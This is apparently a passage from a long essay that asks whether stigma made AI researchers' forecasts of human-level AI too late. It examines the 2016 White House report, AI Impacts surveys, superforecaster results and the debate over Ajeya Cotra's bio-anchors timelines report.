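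On 12 October the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, defined general AI as a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Its technology committee reported a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and agreed with it. In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

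The evidence in the report was more mixed. A footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. Another passage cited Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Those respondents could have agreed with the letter only if they thought it very unlikely by 2036 but at least 50% likely four years later. A second footnote cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips.

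The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", partly because they were distant. It also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones.

In case its date was wrong, it also recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, that the government watch for milestones in other countries, and that companies say when they expected to reach one soon. Researchers had suggested that general AI might be approaching if systems succeeded at broader tasks, such as a robot doing all of a person's routine housecleaning, if a single method replaced several specialised ones, or if there was progress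 on specific problems such as transfer learning. With transfer learning, a system trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry.

Later accounts left out much of this. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) reported that general-intelligence systems "are decades away", without giving the range of opinion. But not everyone worried about superintelligence was offended. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the White House report "very promising" because it recommended research on long-term risks, and quoted the passage about general AI being decades away without complaint.

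Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was less satisfied. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected to a passage comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so "to avoid alarming the public". That would be shading, but he offered no evidence of what they privately believed.

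### "At least decades", ten years later

The covering letter's forecast runs until October 2036, so it is too early to score, but it looks much less likely to prove right than it did. The White House definition is closer to what Legg calls full AGI than to minimal AGI, and he forecasts even full AGI for between about 2031 and 2034. Gary Marcus still doubts that AGI is near, and many researchers in expert surveys give dates after 2036.

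Etzioni's anonymous Fellows were at least as cautious as the White House, which suggests the caution was sincere. If the forecast fails, that won't show that officials or researchers hid what they believed.

The committee's milestones are easier to check than its date. Language models now translate between many pairs of languages and write Russian poetry using one general method, so the second and third kinds of sign have largely appeared. No robot is yet known to do the full range of housework as well as a person. The Stanford panel's guess about what work would be left for people has proved less accurate. In its policy chapter, republished as the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* (2021), the panel expected people to concentrate on tasks that machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression".

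## Surveys of AI researchers: did stigma push forecasts later?

Etzioni's anonymous poll covered superintelligence and reached only 80 people. Since 2012, others have run larger surveys about human-level AI, which allow a better test of whether stigma led researchers to give later forecasts than they believed.

### What stigma predicts

If researchers hid short timelines to protect their reputations, they should give earlier dates anonymously than in public. People who had already accepted the stigma, such as those who attended the AGI conferences, should expect AGI sooner than mainstream researchers say they do. Forecasts of smaller milestones should also turn out to be too late.

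The best test would be to ask the same researchers for a date both publicly and anonymously, because anonymity removes the penalty but leaves the evidence unchanged. Nobody seems to have done this. AI Impacts, the research project behind the longest series of surveys, once made a rough comparison between dates people had volunteered in public and survey answers from similar groups. The survey dates were about a decade later, whereas stigma should have made them earlier. This is weak evidence against stigma, because people who expect AGI in 2150 have little reason to announce it, so the public dates probably came mostly from people who expected it soon.

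The other two predictions could come true without any stigma, because AGI conferences attract people who expect AGI, and researchers may honestly have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Specialists and the mainstream, 2012–13

The best comparison of AGI specialists with the mainstream comes from a survey that the philosopher Vincent Müller ran with Nick Bostrom. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, a repost of a paper from about ten years earlier) reports a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by around 2040 to 2050. It defines HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Later surveys set a harder standard, using the same term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

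They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The dates below are the median answers for each group.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
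| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI specialists' 50% date was 2040, ten years earlier than that of the most cited researchers, as the stigma hypothesis predicts. But in 2012, that was still about 28 years away. If the people least embarrassed by the subject thought human-level AI would take that long, it is hard to believe that many mainstream researchers secretly expected it within ten years.

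The 10% dates are more favourable to the hypothesis. At least half of the 29 highly cited researchers who replied gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024. Someone who thinks that may disagree with an early forecast but can't reasonably treat the forecaster as a crank. Yet Legg's colleagues were leaving AGI out of their papers at about this time for fear of being called cranks. So there may have been a gap between what eminent researchers thought possible and what the field said publicly, though 29 people is a small sample.

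The combined date of 2040, which the White House report quoted in 2016, came largely from attendees of the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies because they were much more likely to answer.

### Four surveys of published researchers

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first, which she and her colleagues sent in 2016 to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. All four surveys use the stricter definition of HLMI and ask when it will be feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

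*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that for the second survey, in the summer of 2022, AI Impacts again invited authors from the same two conferences. AI Impacts left a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues out of the series because they had changed the definition of HLMI. The third survey, in October 2023, covered six publication venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its results from 2,778 people.

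AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake.

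| Survey | Answers analysed | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts later restated the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2060. The combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and about 18 years away at the end of 2024.

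The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast date for HLMI moved 12 years closer in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. The change suggests that many researchers had sincerely expected HLMI much later and then changed their minds. In Kuran's theory, public opinion can also shift suddenly because people start saying what they already thought, but AI Impacts collected these answers privately. If researchers had believed in short timelines all along and had only become willing to say so in 2023, their private answers in 2022 should already have given early dates and should barely have changed the next year.

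This test has two weaknesses. AI Impacts tripled the number of venues between the two surveys, so part of the shift could come from a different mix of people. Stigma could also affect sincere, private answers by discouraging researchers from thinking about AGI at all. A researcher who considers the question disreputable may never form her own view and may instead repeat whatever date sounds normal.

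In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast for HLMI was 30 years away among respondents with first degrees from Asia and 74 years away among those with first degrees from North America. Most of the recorded embarrassment after the AI winters is American or British, so this gap is roughly what one would expect if the embarrassment had stayed with people trained there. But Japan had its own disappointment in the 1980s with the government's Fifth Generation computer project, and researchers' backgrounds differ in many other ways. Respondents with more citations did not give clearly different dates from those with fewer. If fear for their careers had shaped the answers, one would expect junior researchers, who have the most to lose, to give later dates than famous ones.

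### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked other respondents a second question, about the full automation of labour. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, HLMI covers every task and full automation covers every occupation.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor should arrive at nearly the same time. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the surveys put full automation between 56 and 105 years later. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered about HLMI (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023) and 774 about full automation (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions, and the wording and order of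 the questions must have produced the difference.

People asked about occupations first had to forecast when particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated, then name a job they thought would be among the last to go, and only then give a date for all occupations. Picturing the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a late date, while someone who reads "every task" may picture translating a page or writing a program. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey still don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it.

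If changing "task" to "occupation" can move the answer by half a century or more, respondents can't have had a firm date in mind. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the two forecasts moved in opposite directions: the date for HLMI became two years earlier, and the date for full automation became 26 years later. *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a question on a small prediction market, gives the 2016 date for full automation and describes the two milestones as arguably much the same. Traders put a 69% chance on the next survey giving a date for full automation after 2080, and the survey gave 2098.

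The earlier of the two dates usually gets the publicity. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace admitted that leaving out the automation answers biased her headline figure, so critics who say the surveys help make AGI look close have a point. It is harder to show that stigma pushed the answers later. The forecasts of the specialists and the most cited researchers in 2012–13 were ten years apart, and a gap of 56 years or more caused by wording could easily hide an effect of that size.

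The published dates also depend on how thousands of answers are combined. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, showing the probability that person gives to each future year, and then merges the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 10%, 20% and 90% chance by 2050. The average is 40% but the median is 20%, so a forecast built on medians would reach 50% later. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent thought full automation had a 50% chance within 100 years, while the combined forecast was 122 years.

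Readers can also confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, but then explains HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is Müller and Bostrom's easier standard.

### Who answers

Researchers with short timelines may be more or less willing than others to answer a survey, and either would distort the result. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 300 have short timelines. Some of them find the subject awkward, so only 10% of the 300 reply, compared with 20% of the other 700. The survey receives 30 replies from researchers with short timelines and 140 from everyone else. About 18% of replies therefore come from researchers with short timelines, although they make up 30% of the field.

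If people with short timelines are instead more eager to reply, and the response rates are reversed, 60 of the 300 reply along with 70 of the 700 others, and short timelines make up 46% of the sample. The overall response rate is 17% in the first case and 13% in the second. Both are similar to the rates AI Impacts gets, so we can't tell from the overall rate which distortion has occurred. A low response rate alone doesn't distort the result. If both groups replied at 5%, the share of short timelines would be correct.

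AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how Grace's team tried to limit and measure response bias in its 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. The team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to answer as the average, and those who did answer expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined forecast slightly earlier. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited, and their answers differed mainly in expecting less extreme outcomes.

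Grace also knows of a few people who refused to take part because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that they could make up as much as 10% of those who didn't reply, but she thinks this is unlikely. She doesn't say whether their timelines were short or long.

Other readers have suspected the opposite bias. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. Grace answers this kind of objection by noting that only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction. This supports the risk figures more than the dates, since someone can be unworried about extinction and still expect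 HLMI soon.

A more serious gap is that the 2024 survey probably included too few staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts recruits from. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively. If that difference extends to timelines, including more company staff would have made the survey's forecasts earlier.

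Employees of AI companies may also know things that outsiders don't. In November 2026 the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, but that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report because it was proprietary. An academic who gives a later date than an Anthropic engineer may therefore just have seen less evidence, and she has no way to check how good the engineer's evidence is.

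### What NLP researchers thought their colleagues believed

A survey can detect pluralistic ignorance if it also asks people to guess what their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues did this for natural language processing (NLP) in their 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey. The 327 respondents had all recently published at the field's main venues, and 73% worked in universities. They were about 5% of those eligible.

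Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the community should use. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. In both cases, respondents' guesses about how many colleagues would agree were close to the real figure.

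That is good evidence against a hidden majority in 2022. If most NLP researchers had taken AGI seriously while believing that nearly everyone else thought it was nonsense, their guesses would have been far below 58%.

The other answers suggest that the guesses contained information, though averages of blind guesses could also have landed near the true figure of 58%, since such averages tend to fall near the middle. About half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, but their guesses of that share were at least 12 points too low. They evidently thought that this opinion was unfashionable, but didn't think the same of concern about AGI.

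The method could also detect a hidden majority. Two-thirds of respondents thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but respondents expected that share to be 19 points lower. Michael and colleagues suggested that people with this view might be less willing to voice it in public, or that others might see them as less typical than they were.

The largest error was in the opposite direction. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents guessed, on average, that 47% would. They probably overestimated the share because believers in scaling were prominent on Twitter and at the big companies. In 2022, doubters may not have known that they were a large majority.

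The survey provides little evidence about when researchers expected AGI, since someone may think it deserves attention now and still expect it in 80 years. The answers also come from 2022, when OpenAI and DeepMind had been hiring openly for years and GPT-3 was two years old. Nobody asked AI researchers to guess their colleagues' opinions between 2010 and 2015, when Legg and Altman say the subject was hardest to raise. A hidden group with short timelines could have existed then without showing up in a survey.

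AAAI surveyed researchers for its presidential panel's 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about current approaches, so a respondent who doubted them could still expect somebody to invent a better one soon, though the press often took the result to mean that AGI was far away.

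Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. In it, 52.4% thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views. The 22.3% who thought AGI had already arrived were using a loose standard, which counts any system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is far too small to compare with AI Impacts' date of 2042, which is based on a definition that also requires machines to do physical work.

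### Forecasters without an AI career

The strongest challenge to the stigma explanation comes from superforecasters, who had no reason to fear AI researchers' opinion. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought 89 of them together with 80 experts on various risks to humanity, including AI. Both groups forecast, among many other things, how well AI would do on several tests.

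The institute published its scoring of the short-term forecasts in September 2025. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to AI systems doing at least as well as they did.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
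| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

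People whose careers had nothing to do with AI underestimated its progress by more than people who worked on it or studied its risks. If fear of colleagues' disapproval had been the main reason for late forecasts, we would expect the reverse. A simpler explanation is that superforecasters start from base rates, meaning how often or how fast similar things have happened before, and adjust from there. This works well for elections and wars, where dramatic change is rare, but fails when progress speeds up, because the past rate is then too low.

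The comparison isn't a perfect control. The experts knew more about AI, so they could have made their forecasts a little too cautious and still beaten the superforecasters. Superforecasters also read what experts write, so if stigma had made the published consensus too cautious, they would have absorbed some of that caution without feeling any pressure themselves. They also have a reputation for sobriety to protect. But the gap between the groups is large, and to explain it, stigma would have had to reach the superforecasters indirectly and affect them more than the people it was aimed at.

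The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted some achievements too late and others too early. Their combined answers gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, by about 2050. In late 2025 a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by 2022, but none could. A researcher who was hiding optimism to look respectable would presumably have hidden it about laundry too. Researchers seem to have sincerely misjudged which tasks were hard, a mistake James Allen had admitted in 1998.

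### The institute's expert panel

FRI has since set up a panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, and that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI laboratories. The experts also disagree widely. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

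A separate 2026 study, summarised in Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, asked 38 superforecasters, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 401 members of the public which of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 was most likely. The superforecasters leaned towards slow progress, while the AI specialists and the public were somewhat more optimistic. The specialists also expected more economic growth from AI than the others did, which may partly be "talking your own book", or promoting one's own business, according to the summary. If so, working in AI now pushes forecasts earlier.

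Superforecasters may still be too cautious, and so may the experts. Both groups underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament.

The institute's panel of experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and their average answer was 23%. In its early reports, the institute presented this as if the experts had given the scenario a 23% chance. The two can be very different, because an expert who is nearly certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, as one of them notes under *Introducing LEAP*.

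### Telling the explanations apart

Question framing is the only influence on forecasts that the surveys properly isolate, because AI Impacts assigned its questions at random. It also has the largest effect, at more than 50 years in every survey. Any date for human-level AI taken from these surveys therefore reflects the question asked as well as the respondents' opinions.

Honest error is also well established, at least for tests and contests that have since been decided. The superforecasters' results show that a cautious method can lead to such errors without social pressure. It is harder to tell how much of the researchers' lateness came from similar caution and how much from not understanding what more computing power would do, because both produce the same late dates and could easily have affected the same researcher in 2016.

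The surveys suggest that stigma had a smaller effect than Legg and Altman recall. Researchers' private answers changed sharply in 2023, but they would have stayed the same if researchers had only been hiding their opinions in public. NLP researchers in 2022 also estimated their colleagues' views of AGI fairly accurately. Stigma could still explain part of the ten-year gap between the specialists and the most cited researchers in 2012–13, and it could have reduced the number of people in the field before anyone surveyed it. Nobody has comparable answers from before 2016, so stigma could also have been strong then and weak by 2022.

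A fairly cheap experiment could measure how much of the stigma remains. Researchers could tell a random half of survey respondents that their forecasts would appear under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. If the named half gave later dates, the difference would be the effect of being named. At a laboratory where most of the staff expect AGI within a few years, the named half might instead give earlier dates.

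## Open Philanthropy's 2020 timelines report

Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Muehlhauser wrote his history of AI forecasts, never treated AGI as an embarrassing subject. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10%, while the White House called general AI very unlikely over the same period. The next year the foundation gave money to OpenAI. Its critics instead accuse it of settling on a forecast date late enough to sound respectable.

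The dispute is mostly about *Draft report on AI timelines*, which Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation, released in September 2020. Cotra (2020) asked readers not to spread the report's graphics on social media, because its conclusions didn't yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view" and might contain errors. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took this to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, to 20–30% a year.

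### Estimating a date from brains and evolution

Cotra compared the computation needed to train a transformative system with the computation somebody could afford to buy. She measured both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 FLOP.

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative system would need, so she estimated it from six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of her title. Three of them assume a neural network about as large as the human brain and differ in the horizon, which is roughly how long the system must work on an attempt before it gets feedback. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a scientific project might need weeks of work, and therefore much more computation, for each lesson.

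| Anchor | Comparison | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's learning from birth to adulthood | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons of seconds to minutes | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3×10^33 | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons of hours or days | 30% | 3×10^34 | 2 years |
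| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons of weeks to years | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra left the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The last column shows how much she allowed for algorithmic progress, since researchers keep finding ways to train the same system with less computation.

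She then multiplied projected spending by projected FLOP per dollar to estimate how much computation a developer could buy. She started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, doubling about every two and a half years, and expected somebody to spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. That would buy about 4×10^26 FLOP. By then the short-horizon requirement would have fallen from 10^31 FLOP to about 3×10^30, so the run would still be about 8,000 times too small.

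Cotra gave each anchor a wide probability distribution instead of a single value. From each distribution she calculated the probability that the training requirement would be affordable by a given year, and her forecast for that year is the weighted sum of these probabilities. The forecast is for when somebody could afford the training, and building the system would take longer.

In 2020 Cotra estimated a roughly 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She also published conservative and aggressive versions with other assumptions, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists their medians as 2090 and 2040. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version and 45% in the aggressive one. Her best guess was about ten years earlier than the 2061 estimate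 that AI Impacts had obtained from published researchers in 2016, so she was not simply repeating the field's opinion.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. Her new estimates were a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had set the bar too high. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science, but she now thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. If the field needs ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI programmers make it ten times faster, the work would take one year. Machine-learning work also seemed easier to learn from short tasks, so she put more weight on short horizons and on simply enlarging language models to about the size of a brain.

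Other changes were more mechanical. A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. At her assumed rate of improvement, that is about eight years of hardware progress, though the forecast moves by less than eight years because spending and algorithms are improving too. She had also extended past trends in spending and research without considering that profitable early products could attract more money. Deep learning had meanwhile continued to improve with scale, and AI systems had done well on some benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected.

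Cotra described social pressures on her forecast in both directions. She wrote that a large change would make people think less of her earlier judgment, which gave her an incentive to change it slowly. But most of her friends and colleagues expected transformative AI soon. Over two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short, although economists and most machine-learning researchers would have said the opposite. She also said she would probably be "less sheepish about expressing urgency" when recruiting people to work on AI safety, so embarrassment had affected how she talked, at least a little. She didn't say that it had affected her forecast.

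A reader of Stein-Perlman's (2022) *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* asked for the title to mention the 15% chance of TAI by 2030, saying that people might otherwise think Cotra expected everything to be fine until 2040.

### The input that was most wrong

By 2026 a median in the 2050s seemed late to most people who followed the subject. Scott Alexander tried to explain why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. He found that Cotra had been right about much that her critics doubted. Progress had come mainly from more computation, and spending had grown about as she predicted. The anchors mattered less than people had expected because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out.

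Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, she assumed a rate of about 30% a year, but the rate measured from data collected by the research group Epoch AI was about 200%. Including the other inputs, she expected the effective computation behind the best systems to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

Differences in annual growth compound quickly. The medium-horizon anchor requires nearly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than GPT-3 used. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, which gives 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2032.

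Correcting a full model gave a result close to this rough calculation. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's report that allowed AI to speed up its own development. By Alexander's account, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Epoch's figures then moved it to 2030. But the recalculation Alexander relied on, *Takeoff speeds update*, also lowered Davidson's estimate of the computation AGI would need, because it judged that AI could already automate something like 1–10% of the tasks in AI research. The faster growth rates are therefore not the only reason for the 2030 date.

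Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that there was "massive room for judgment" about it. But her model did not include enough uncertainty about the rate of that progress. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had objected that Cotra used single fixed values instead of distributions for variables such as algorithmic efficiency. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as 2030.

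### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked the method in December 2021, in an essay calling biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He thought nobody could know the anchors and expected new techniques to make them irrelevant. He later summarised his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, but that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

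Four years later, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that bad timelines had controlled the foundation's grants, and that it had publicly promoted them at the expense of saner beliefs. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5% represented the foundation's view. He also recalled them saying that MIRI, which he co-founded, should expect those views to decide its chances of funding. He had a stake in the matter, but he invited people who had been there to prove him wrong.

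Yudkowsky accepted that the staff had been earnest, but thought they had unconsciously shaded their views because they didn't realise how hard it is to form beliefs that aren't influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". In a later comment, he said that the foundation had "miraculously" arrived at opinions that balanced the looks it got from the people it cared about. He therefore counted only opinions from before ChatGPT, since its release had changed which forecasts earned contempt.

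One of Alexander's readers made the argument more precisely, suggesting that social pressure might have more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance. If she had got algorithmic progress right, the reader suggested, she might have adjusted some other input until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader was accusing her of the motivated reasoning most people do most of the time, not of deliberate deception.

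Cotra's model left users a lot of freedom in choosing inputs. In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't just admit that they started from an intuition and then looked for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central role.

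### The replies

Alexander had considered the possibility of social pressure and came to think it less likely. Cotra knew of only two papers that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically. In the one she mainly used, the computation needed to match AlexNet at recognising images had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, because researchers had been optimising directly for that narrow test and nobody could do that for a system that didn't exist yet.

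A wish to look respectable could have influenced Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving time. A halving every 16 months means that algorithms become about 1.7 times as efficient each year. Her adjustments reduced that to about 1.3 times, and the measured rate was 3 times. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustments account for roughly 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3, so most of the error came from the paper's estimate, even if embarrassment explained every adjustment.

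Alexander's reader had a good answer. Cotra's 2022 revision moved her median ten years earlier without relying on a new estimate of algorithmic progress, mostly by changing other things, such as the bar for transformative AI and the horizon. So she could reasonably have reached an earlier date in 2020, despite the shortage of papers on algorithmic progress.

She also said the 2022 changes came more from thinking and talking to people than from events. Social influence may have played a part, but by her account the people around her were pushing her towards shorter timelines. The revision came a few months before ChatGPT, when, in Yudkowsky's view, it was still more respectable to forecast a late date.

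Several people who knew the foundation disputed his description of its beliefs. In the same discussion, one wrote that many staff had expected transformative AI within 30 years. As far as the writer could tell, most of the foundation's AI safety grants were aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Someone who had worked on Davidson's model said that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, although the report came out two months after ChatGPT. The delay was for new features, feedback and checks.

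Yudkowsky also pointed to a contest in which the foundation invited people to change its views and, he said, gave all the prize money to critics who argued for longer timelines or lower risk. Those awards seem to fit the preference he alleged, but by his own rule the contest shouldn't count, because it took place in 2023, after ChatGPT.

Others objected that nobody yet knows whether the 2050 forecast was wrong. Matthew Barnett wrote under Yudkowsky's post that his own median for AI meeting Cotra's definition was around 2045, and that he thought 2050 still reasonable. Her definition requires AI that makes the economy grow by 20–30% a year, which is more demanding than a machine that can do most office work. A commenter on LessWrong added that prominent forecasts of AGI by 2027, including Anthropic's, might be much too early, in which case Cotra would deserve credit for resisting them. The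 commenter also noted that in 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. If dangerous AI arrived after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied forecasts would have been less accurate than Cotra's explicit ones.

In 2017, a couple of leading safety researchers in this circle argued for AGI within five years, an episode the philosopher William MacAskill recalled as the "Great AI Timelines Scare." He thought they were right about the importance of scale but much too early on the date. Anyone at Open Philanthropy who remembered this had good reason to be cautious about short forecasts in 2020.

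### Karnofsky and the experts

Karnofsky's 2021 essays show more directly that the foundation's leaders thought about credibility. In "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild", he admitted that his claim about this century sounded too strange to take seriously, but argued that the alternatives were also strange on reflection. In another essay, he wrote that no field of experts studied the subject of his forecast, so it neither contradicted an expert consensus nor had the support of one. He knew that some readers would therefore dismiss it.

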